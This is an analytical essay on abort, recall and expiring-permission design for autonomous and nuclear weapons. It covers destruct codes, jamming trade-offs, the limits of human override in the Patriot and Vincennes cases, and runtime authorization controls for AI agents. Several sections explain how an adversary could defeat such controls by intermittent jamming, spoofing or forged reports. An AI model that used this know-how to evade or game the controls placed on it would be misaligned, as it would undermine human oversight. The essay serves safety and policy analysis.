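Once a weapon has authentication, its default rule determines who benefits from jamming. If the weapon stops by default, any ship it hunts can try to save itself by jamming. If it continues by default, jamming does not help the ship, but a faction that opposes a ceasefire can block the recall command. Targets are likely to jam far more often than such factions, since every target wants to survive, but a faction's jamming could do more harm. A weapon's abort threshold reflects the trade-off between these two risks.

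### A code that destroys a missile in flight

A nuclear missile is an extreme case of continuing by default, because no signal can stop it after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel designed a system to destroy missiles launched by accident or without authority. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to disarm or destroy such a weapon, but that the United States had never deployed the means to do it.

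In Frankel's design, satellites and radars detect the launch, and officials with the authority to order a launch decide whether to abort it. A control centre then sends a destruct code by satellite to a receiver on the part of the missile that carries the warhead. Frankel calculated that the satellite needs a transmitter of at most 12 watts. The centre also tells the threatened country where the missile is, so that the country can see for itself that the danger has passed. Because an ordinary explosion might only simulate the warhead's destruction, he also considered a very small nuclear explosion in space, which X-ray detectors could confirm. A cruise missile could instead disarm its warhead and turn towards an empty stretch of ocean.

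The destruct code is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. Frankel preferred this to an encrypted phrase such as "destroy the weapon", because someone who intercepts one random number learns nothing about the next. His example is a string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. A computer could run through all of them quickly, so the missile accepts only a limited number of tries. With 100 tries, an enemy has about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. If 1,000 missiles each have their own code and allow 100 tries, the chance of destroying any of them is about one in 43,000.

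The slow radio link gives further protection. It carries 160 bits, or five codes, a second, so a ten-minute window has room for about 3,000 codes. Even if the missile checked all of them, the chance that any was correct would be less than one in a million.

Limiting the number of tries creates a weakness that Frankel does not discuss. If the missile stops accepting codes after 100 wrong ones, an enemy can send 100 wrong codes and lock out the owner. Frankel would keep the receiver's frequency and opening times secret and change them periodically, which would make this harder.

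The owner also has to change the codes from time to time, in case a spy has copied them. The missile generates a new code, encrypts it with a random key that it and the control centre already hold, and sends the result. To encrypt the code, the missile compares it with the key one digit at a time and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. In Frankel's example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011. The control centre repeats the comparison with its own copy of the key and gets 011010 back, while an eavesdropper without the key cannot recover the code. This method, called a one-time pad, is unbreakable only if the key is random and never reused.

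### Spies, split codes and a switch for wartime

A good code does not protect against a spy who steals it. Stealing the codes kept at one missile field would endanger only the missiles there, but centres higher in the chain of command hold more codes and are therefore more valuable targets. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate groups, or splitting each code between several centres so that no single centre could send it.

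To illustrate the effect of splitting, suppose the leadership can reach each centre 90% of the time, there is a 1% chance that a spy has broken into any given centre, and all of these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the owner can send the code | Chance that a spy can steal it |
|---|---|---|
| One centre holds the whole code | 90% | 1% |
| Two centres hold a part each, and both parts are necessary | 81% | 0.01% |
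| Three centres hold a part each, and any two are enough | 97% | 0.03% |

Requiring both of two parts makes theft much less likely but also makes the system easier to block, since the loss of either centre disables it. Requiring any two of three parts makes both theft and blocking less likely than with a single centre.

The figures for theft assume that one part is useless alone. That is false if the owner simply cuts a 32-digit binary code in half, because a spy with one half has to guess only the other 16 digits. With 100 tries, the spy would have about a 1 in 655 chance of succeeding. The owner can avoid this by keeping a random key in one centre and the code disguised with that key in the other, since neither reveals anything without the other. Cryptographers can also split a code into three parts so that any two recover it but one alone reveals nothing.

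None of this reduces the risk to zero. Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Frankel's answer was to give the missile different settings for peace and war. In peacetime and during a crisis, the missile responds to the destruct code. Once the leadership has irrevocably decided to attack, it can send a separate disable code that permanently switches off the destruct system, so that a stolen destruct code has no effect.

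Once the disable code is used at the start of a deliberate nuclear war, the missile cannot be recalled, even if a ceasefire is reached during its flight. Frankel's design therefore protects mainly against unauthorized launches, and much less against orders that a leader comes to regret. He made an exception for missiles launched on warning of an incoming attack. Leaders would leave the destruct system active on those, which would give them about 20 extra minutes to discover that the warning was false.

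The disable code is also a new secret to protect, because someone who steals it could make an unauthorised launch unstoppable. Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command even when lower commanders have received the power to launch.

### The Air Force's objection

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, reportedly refused to fit operational missiles with the explosives that test missiles usually carried so that controllers could destroy them by radio if they strayed. SAC feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes this account from the journalist Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Schlosser also quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, as objecting that a recall or self-destruct mechanism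 would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapon into a dud.

Other sources support the technical part of the account. Energy Daily reports that a Minuteman III test flight was terminated after an unexpected event, and Frankel likewise notes that a safety officer can destroy a test missile but not an operational one. The evidence for SAC's motive is weaker, because it comes second-hand from Schlosser's book. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and spoke to former senior officials, but he found no official study of destruct systems for nuclear missiles in flight. SAC could have rejected the idea without a formal study, or kept a study secret. Either way, he found no evidence that the Air Force had compared the risk of sabotage with the risk of a mistaken launch.

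The fear is reasonable even if nobody studied it. If all of the roughly 400 land-based American missiles accepted the same code, someone who stole it could destroy them all in flight. Separate codes would limit the loss. But Power's objection concerned insiders, and a longer or more random code does not stop someone with legitimate access to it. Split codes and the disable code help against insiders, though not against one who tampers with the receiver. Allen and Levin acknowledge that their proposal assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

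Allen and Levin want the United States to add a one-way abort link to its new Sentinel missile, with codes that the missile's owner sets just before launch. They argue that officials have underestimated how well modern cryptography and chip security can keep an enemy out. These measures protect better against forged signals than against blocked ones. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and hot gas around the falling warhead blocks radio for much of the last minute. An abort command that did not arrive earlier in the flight would have only a few seconds to work.

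### Permissions that expire

A weapon whose permission expires can stop without receiving a message. Its owner sets a time limit, an area limit or both before launch, and the weapon stops when its own clock or position estimate reaches the limit. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time, place and conditions should break it off or get further input from an operator, according to an August 2026 article by independent researcher Burak Oktenli for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

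*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a fictional search-and-rescue drone whose authority can both expire and be recalled. If the owner cancels the mission while the link is down, the cancellation takes effect when the link returns. If the drone reaches a limit in its mission plan before then, its authority lapses.

A time limit involves the same trade-off as a default rule. Suppose a submersible's permission to attack lasts for a fixed period, and each contact with its owner renews it. Suppose also that the submersible attacks an average of 0.02 times an hour, as in the earlier example. In the worst case, someone cuts all contact right after a renewal, just as a ceasefire begins.

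| Each renewal lasts | Chance of at least one attack during the ceasefire | Longest jamming an enemy needs to disarm the weapon in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 38% | 24 hours |
| 3 days | 76% | 3 days |
| 2 weeks | Over 99% | 2 weeks |

If a weapon disarms after a set period without contact, a shorter period makes it less likely to attack after missing an abort order but lets an enemy disarm it with less jamming. The right length depends on how long the enemy can keep jamming. If the enemy can block a submersible's contacts for a few hours but not a whole day, a 24-hour period keeps the weapon working and still limits the harm after a ceasefire. These limits also depend on a clock and a position estimate that the enemy may be able to spoof.

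Limits of this kind are more than a century old. Besides its one-hour limit for drifting mines, the 1907 Hague convention prohibited anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose and torpedoes that stay live after missing. A simple mechanism can detect that a mine has broken loose or that a torpedo has missed, but it cannot detect a ceasefire without receiving a message. An anchored mine that stays on its mooring can therefore remain dangerous long after the war.

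Self-destruct mechanisms can also fail. A US military specification for mines, under the heading *Disposition of Duds*, defines a "hazardous dud" as an armed mine that explodes after its programmed self-destruct time. It may explode because something disturbs it or its power source runs down. If 1% of 10,000 mines failed this way, 100 would still be dangerous after the date their owner had promised the field would be safe.

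American nuclear launch codes show the danger of a permission that does not expire automatically. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that a president who orders a limited strike may release extra unlock codes in case a missile fails or communications break down. Crews can still use those codes after the president rules out further strikes. To cancel them, the military has to carry new codes and equipment to each missile base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port.

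### Approvals that go out of date

A weapon's software may approve an attack before it happens, and the reason for the attack can disappear in between. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a remedy for the same problem in software that trades shares. Each change in the program's authority gets a new version number. Suppose the program approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. If the program's trading limit falls before the order goes out, the version changes to 42 and a final check rejects the order as out of date.

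A weapon could make the same check between choosing a target and firing. This would catch an approval that had gone out of date inside the weapon, for instance if a recall command arrived after the software had queued the attack. It would not help a weapon that is out of contact, which could not detect that version 42 existed.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) describes a stricter approach in which software must re-establish its authority from current evidence at the moment of each action, and refuses to act if it cannot. The paper proves that such a system will eventually resume work, but only if it can observe the necessary conditions again. A jammer can block those observations, so the design reduces attacks that exploit outdated authority but causes more false aborts.

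### Bombers that needed a go order

SAC's bombers followed the opposite default from its missiles. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes how an alert could send crews from some 70 bases towards their targets by way of a "Fail Safe point", which changed with each mission. By the usual account, a crew that reached this point without a valid go order turned back. This was the less harmful outcome if the alert was false, but it also meant that an enemy could turn the bombers around in a real alert by blocking the go order.

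Power, who reportedly opposed a recall mechanism for missiles, also commanded these bombers. The two positions are compatible because a false abort does much less harm with a bomber, which can land, refuel and take off again, whereas a missile that destroys itself is lost. The Cato Institute's *Buying the Bang for Fewer Bucks* lists the ability to recall bombers after launch among their advantages. The bombers also had crews, who could question a suspicious message.

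Mixing weapons that have different defaults for when communication fails makes it less likely that a military loses all of them at once. A country with both bombers and missiles can have its bombers turn back unless they receive a go order. A false alarm can then send out the bombers without starting a war, and an enemy who blocks the order still faces the missiles. A navy could divide its twenty submersibles in a similar way, with ten that stop when they lose contact and ten that continue. Jamming would then disarm only ten of them in wartime. But if someone blocked news of a ceasefire, the other ten would go on attacking, so mixing defaults does not protect a ceasefire that requires every weapon to stop.

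### Shrinking at once and returning slowly

A data link may drop, return for a few seconds and drop again, so a weapon needs rules for both removing and restoring permissions. Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may take without fresh human input. He proposes that this set shrink immediately when the evidence behind it fails, but expand again only after the evidence has been good for some time.

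His example is a loitering weapon that has lost its data link and reliable satellite navigation, while smoke and decoys obscure its target. It correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link comes back for a moment. If one good reading restores full permission, the enemy can control when the weapon may attack by switching a jammer on and off. For example, the enemy could let permission return just as the weapon's camera picks up a decoy.

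The rule also prevents what Oktenli calls permission flapping, in which a weapon keeps switching between "attack" and "do not attack" because its evidence hovers around a threshold. Thermostats avoid a similar problem by using two thresholds. If the heating turns on at 19°C and off at 21°C, small changes around 20°C do not switch it.

Depending on the weapon, regaining permission could require good readings over a longer period, confirmation from an independent source, or new input from an operator. Oktenli does not propose a single waiting time for all weapons, because a defensive gun facing many missiles cannot wait as long as a loitering weapon near civilians. He also wants restored permission to last only while the evidence for it still applies. If the weapon loses the target and finds another, the earlier readings no longer justify an attack.

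Suppose that under jamming each reading has a 0.3 chance of looking clean, independently of the others. A rule that requires one clean reading restores permission after about three readings on average. The chance that a given ten consecutive readings all look clean is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. Requiring a longer run also delays a real recovery, because some readings look bad even without jamming. If 95% of readings look clean after the jamming ends, the average waits are as follows.

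| Clean readings in a row needed | Average wait during jamming | Average wait after jamming ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3 readings | About 1 reading |
| 5 | About 590 readings | About 6 readings |
| 10 | About 242,000 readings | About 13 readings |
| 100 | Practically for ever | About 3,400 readings |

Requiring ten clean readings in a row looks like the best choice here because it adds little delay after a real recovery and makes an accidental return of permission rare, although the risk builds up over time. At ten readings a second, the weapon takes 36,000 readings in an hour, and the chance that ten in a row look clean at some point in that hour is about 14%.

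An enemy can also prevent the readings from being independent. If it jams for seven seconds, pauses for three and repeats, 30% of the readings still look clean, but they arrive in runs of about 30. The weapon would regain its permission one second into the first pause. Requiring 100 clean readings would defeat this pattern, but the weapon would then wait more than five minutes on average after a real recovery, and the enemy could pause for longer. Confirmation from a source that the jammer cannot affect is therefore better protection than requiring a longer run.

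Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a similar rule for software agents. Their simulation combines trust, stability and risk into one score, which sets an agent's authority at one of six levels. A drop of more than 0.10 in a single step cuts the agent's authority at once. To rise one level, the agent needs three readings in a row clearly above the boundary. The researchers compared this with a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row to raise or lower authority.

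| How conditions got worse | Steps out of 20 with too much authority: fast cut, slow return | Steps out of 20 with too much authority: symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The fast cut worked well when conditions collapsed suddenly but badly when they declined gradually. It responded only to how quickly the score fell, so a slow enough decline never triggered it, however low the score went. An enemy could exploit such a rule by gradually turning up a jammer. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of the score, but they did not test it. Oktenli's version should avoid this problem because it removes a permission whenever a mandatory condition fails, however slowly that happens.

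In the sudden-collapse test, the rule that requires several good readings also made its first increase in authority sooner than the symmetric rule, an average of 10.7 steps after conditions began to improve instead of 17.1. More than half of the increases happened while the agent's trust score was still below 0.60, a threshold Shihab and colleagues chose for the evaluation. Requiring several good readings therefore does not always make a rule slow to increase authority. The simulation used artificial data and no real agent, so it shows how the rules behave but not how often a weapon would face either kind of decline.

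### Whether jamming creates a sanctuary

If a weapon loses permissions whenever its evidence gets worse, an enemy can jam continuously and stay safe. Oktenli replies that keeping full permissions does not defeat jamming either, because the weapon would then attack based on evidence the enemy has already degraded. He recommends deciding before the mission what the weapon may still do when its evidence gets worse. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow its target, pass on data or return to a set area. It might also keep permission to attack certain targets if several independent onboard sensors agree on them.

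How well this answers the objection depends on the target. A Phalanx gun can use its own radar to follow an incoming missile, so losing satellite navigation should not take away its permission to fire. Leys's submersibles have a harder problem, because their sensors may confirm that a ship is a Chinese cruiser but cannot confirm that the war is still going on. If they need outside information to confirm that before attacking, jamming protects the cruiser, even if they can still follow it.

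However, a jammer that transmits all the time reveals its position to any weapon that homes in on radio signals, much as the Harpy homes in on radar. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate. His recovery rule makes it harder to trick the weapon into attacking, but it also makes short bursts of jamming more effective at preventing attacks, since each burst removes permission for longer than the burst lasts. If permission takes 60 seconds of clean readings to return, a one-second burst every minute is enough to keep the weapon from attacking.

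Accepting a delay to avoid a wrongful attack is sensible where the attack would do much more harm than the delay. Otherwise, designers can shorten the recovery period or let the weapon rely on sensors that the jammer does not affect.

### News that can only prompt a query or a pause

News reports are easy to fake, but a weapon can still make some use of them if a report can only cause the weapon to request confirmation from its own side or hold fire for a limited time.

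*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a design in which a software agent must pass certain checks before it acts. If a check fails or returns no result, the agent cannot act. Weaker evidence can draw attention to a problem but can never make up for a failed check. In a weapon built this way, a news report of renewed fighting could not replace a missing go signal.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) adds a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do, which holds even if an enemy controls all the evidence the agent receives. A forged report could not make a weapon with such a ceiling attack a target outside its permitted list. False evidence can still take permissions away, however, so the owner also needs to limit how long a report can restrict the weapon.

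If each report of a ceasefire can make the weapon hold fire for 30 minutes, at most twice a day, an enemy who forges reports can keep it idle for no more than one hour a day. A 30-minute pause would outlast a hoax like the false Associated Press report of 2013, but it would be too short for a real ceasefire if the recall command took several hours to arrive.

A pause is also a practical response to conflicting reports. An Israeli weapon that received conflicting stopping times for the 2025 ceasefire with Iran could have held fire from the earliest time and requested confirmation from its commanders, without having to decide which time was right.

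If the link is down, however, the weapon's query will go unanswered. The weapon could then treat a lost link combined with a ceasefire report as more serious than either alone.

| | Link works | Link is down |
|---|---|---|
| No report of a ceasefire | Continue | Continue until the permission expires |
| Report of a ceasefire | Pause, ask and follow the answer | Hold fire until the link returns |

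Under this rule, jamming alone does not disarm the weapon until its permission expires, and a forged report alone causes only a short pause. A faction that wants the war to continue has to block both the link and the news, which is much harder than blocking the link alone. The target can still escape by forging a report and jamming the link at the same time, and a navy could probably do both. A submersible that transmits a query also risks revealing its position. It could instead come near the surface and only receive, but silence might mean either that its owner had sent nothing or that the enemy was jamming.

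## Whether human override works when information is bad

Most fail-safe designs still rely on a person at some point to answer the weapon's query, send a recall command or restore its permission to attack. Human override, a person's ability to stop or change what the weapon is doing, requires a working link to the weapon, enough time to use that link, information independent of the weapon's, and the willingness to overrule the machine.

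Jamming can remove the link, as it often does in Ukraine. The other three conditions can fail even when the link is perfect.

### Twenty seconds to stop a munition

In a hypothetical example, a munition is flying at 50 metres a second towards a truck when a child climbs in. The munition is 1 km from the last point at which it can be called off, so a stop command must arrive within 20 seconds. Transmitting the video and the command takes 2 seconds in total. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice the child and 10 seconds to decide, which leaves no margin. If the operator hesitated for another 3 seconds, the munition would be 150 metres past that point when the command arrived.

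A better link could save at most 2 of the 20 seconds. A rule agreed before launch, such as "stop if a child appears", could save more by shortening the decision, but only in situations that someone had foreseen. If the weapon travelled at 100 metres a second, the operator would have 10 seconds, which transmission and noticing alone would use up.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American crew in Kuwait was operating a Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. A symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired and hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board.

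The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

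The crew could have stopped the attack by not firing. The inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had little information apart from the computer's, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile. US Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

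On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the military's summary, which found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

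The summary did not explain why all three had made the same error. The second battery had its own radar, but it probably used similar classification software. If so, a flight path that deceived one battery could easily deceive the other, and their agreement was much weaker corroboration than it seemed to the people in the command centre.

The Defense Science Board (2005) noted how rare real missiles were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in about 4,600 for a missile would report as many false missiles as real ones. Operators who knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, but the Board found that operators had learned to trust the software.

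Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of earlier operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot made errors in classifying aircraft and missiles, but that this knowledge did not reach the operators' training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had weakened.

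Two of the 11 engagements (18%) by American Patriot units in the war hit friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the operators' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, as automation gradually turned the crews from operators into supervisors. He does not put most of the blame on the operators.

### When the supervisor reads the same false report

A supervisor who reads only the software's conclusion, "ceasefire confirmed", has no other evidence to check it against. If the software accepts 10% of forged ceasefire notices, the supervisor will accept them too. If the supervisor had separate sources and independently accepted 10% of forgeries, the two together would accept only 1%. Reading the original notice helps if the software has misread it, but not if the notice is a convincing forgery.

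Adding a second operator leaves a similar problem if both see the same display. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, an executive at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, said that in heavy fighting a battery's two operators have "exactly the same display" and confirm targets together. One can catch the other pressing the wrong button, but neither can tell from the display alone that a missile symbol represents a Tornado jet.

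Independent information can also arrive too late. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own jets during a period of frequent Houthi missile attacks. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group first saw a sign of serious trouble when its legal officer noticed friendly markings on something identified as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The call did not depend on the ships' own identification of the target, but it came after they had fired.

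### Petrov's doubt and the *Vincennes*

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person rejecting a machine's false report. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds and the system had registered it as missile launches.

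In later interviews, Petrov gave reasons for doubting the alarm that came mostly from outside the satellite data. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense to him. He also knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, had not confirmed the launches. Still, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50.

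Stanislav Petrov controlled no missiles, so he was not overriding a weapon when he judged the 1983 warning of five incoming American missiles to be false. His job was to advise his superiors, who might also have doubted the warning. The case is still good evidence that a person can use general knowledge to reject a report that looks sound on its own terms. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Software could apply the same rule, but only if a designer had thought of it beforehand. An enemy who knew the rule could also have exploited it by starting a war with five missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

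A person can also overrule a machine that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The crew were as willing to disagree with their system as Petrov was with his, but that willingness helps only when the person's information or reasoning is better than the machine's.

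### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers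 randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7.

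These rates include people who corrected a mistake after good advice, so they don't measure automation bias. The drop among the most knowledgeable participants is less certain than the rest of the curve, because few participants knew much about AI and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate good advice from bad, they examined the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

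| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Times the AI contradicted the first answer | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Participant rejected the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and performance in practice. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but they rejected right advice about as often as the public did. For every case in which cadets accepted wrong advice, there were 11 in which they rejected right advice. Some of these rejections may have come more from confidence in a first answer than from distrust of AI.

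Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage. That is plausible, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were American volunteers, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI systems familiar to many people.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. That is sensible if the only question is how good the adviser is, but risky if an enemy may have forged the adviser's information, because a well-tested system can still give wrong advice when its inputs are false.

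Neither experiment measured failures to act when a machine gives no alert. This is a serious gap for autonomous weapons, since a supervisor may fail to abort an attack because the software has raised no alarm. Participants also gave their own answer before receiving any advice, whereas the Patriot crew began with the computer's label. Answering first probably makes it easier to disagree with the machine.

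A very accurate machine may make its supervisor less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An enemy could exploit this by leaving a weapon's reports alone for months, then forging a single critical one.

### Judgement or mere approval

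Those who want a person to supervise every attack argue that only people can judge context. A duty officer can remember that the foreign minister flew to the peace talks that morning, or call a colleague to check a strange report. Bode and Watts want states to keep direct, real-time human assessment of each targeting decision as a "firewall" that protects compliance with the law. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator involvement and control after the Patriot shootdowns, although its task was to improve the Patriot's performance.

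Others reply that people under time pressure merely approve what the machine proposes. Bode and Watts also worry about this, warning that automation may be making human control of particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful". They conclude that states should strengthen human control, but the same evidence could suggest that human supervisors give false reassurance.

The pressure to approve grows as each person handles more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets is the same, each person has about 100 times as many to check, so an hour for each target would shrink to about 36 seconds.

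Commanders, rather than operators, sometimes decide how much to trust the machine. Early reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If standing orders require operators to trust a machine too much, training them to be sceptical will not solve the problem.

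The case for automation is also strong in missile defence. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. It objected that the crews in Iraq had operated under procedures designed for such attacks while thousands of friendly aircraft flew overhead.

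How much a supervisor can help therefore depends on the weapon and on what else the supervisor knows. If a submersible can wait an hour, an officer has time to ask a government whether a ceasefire has begun. A Patriot crew with one minute and a poor radio can do little to find out what the computer has missed. Training can help crews recognise false alarms, but it has been slow to improve. About ten years after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, still considered Patriot operators' training inadequate for complex engagements.

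### Who could misuse an override

An enemy could use an override by capturing a control station, bribing an officer or threatening their family. It could also phone an honest officer with a forged order. A commander who rejected a ceasefire might misuse the override to cancel a justified abort and let the weapon attack.

Requiring two people to agree makes bribery harder but takes time. Suppose two officers watch the same munition. Each has a 50% chance of deciding on a justified stop in time and a 1% chance of working for the enemy, and these chances are all independent.

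| Rule | Chance of a justified stop in time | Chance that the enemy can stop the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 50% | 1% |
| Either of two officers can stop it | 75% | About 2% |
| Both officers must agree | 25% | 0.01% |

The last row assumes that both officers watch from the start. If the second looks at the video only after the first has decided, and also needs 8 seconds to notice and 10 to decide, the munition travels another 900 metres. Requiring both officers to agree protects less against forgery than against bribery, because one forged order can deceive both.

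If failing to abort is a worse error than aborting needlessly, the owner can make stopping the weapon easier than resuming, as Oktenli's permission rules do. Either of two officers could stop the weapon, but both would have to agree before it resumed. For a gun defending a ship against missiles, the owner might instead require both officers to agree before switching it off.

Authentication takes a computer a small fraction of a second, but it can take a person much longer. An officer who types an eight-character code at two characters a second needs 4 seconds, during which the munition flies 200 metres. In the truck example, that would leave only 6 seconds for the decision. The officer could save that time by logging in before launch, so that the computer authenticates each command automatically, but anyone who then seized the control station could also send commands. Requiring the code only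 to resume an attack would keep the stop command fast and still make it harder for an intruder to restart the weapon.

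## Testing and verification before use

An officer with only ten seconds to act, a poor radio or no link at all depends on what the weapon does by itself, so testers have to find that out before launch. They have to show that the weapon stops when it should, that it keeps going when it should, and that it still does both while an enemy interferes. A narrower test could pass a useless weapon. For example, a weapon that never attacks would pass a test consisting only of simulated ceasefires, and a weapon without a receiver would pass one consisting only of forged recall commands.

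### Rules that testers can check completely

The designers of a closed rule can list its inputs. Suppose a submersible may attack only if its timer is still running, its position estimate lies inside the permitted area, it has received no valid recall command, and its software has classified the target as a warship. These four conditions have 16 possible combinations, and the submersible should attack in only one of them. A tester can try all 16 in an afternoon. Real software also stores earlier events, such as a recall command that arrived an hour ago, but engineers can use programs called model checkers to check every state a small piece of software can reach.

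Codes are also closed inputs. If testers switch off the limit on tries for Frankel's 32-bit destruct code and send a million codes a second, they can try every value in about 72 minutes and confirm that only one works. They could never try every value of a 128-bit code, but they can prove, for every possible input, that the comparison program accepts a code only if all the bits match.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, for instance that the clock is right, the chip works and the key is secret. Engineers can also overlook an input that is easy to list. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) recounts how six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line in February 2007. Their software apparently could not handle the sudden change of date. A weapon with an expiry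 date relies on the same kind of date calculation.

No one can list every possible input to a weapon that reads open text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test.

Proving that a weapon responds correctly to messages would require an exact definition of the messages that should stop it. That definition cannot be based on text alone, because the same message, such as "A ceasefire began at noon," can be true one day and forged the next. Testers can measure whether the software interprets a message correctly. To learn whether the weapon stops only for real ceasefires, they also have to guess what an enemy will send and test how the weapon checks a message's source.

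### The rule of three

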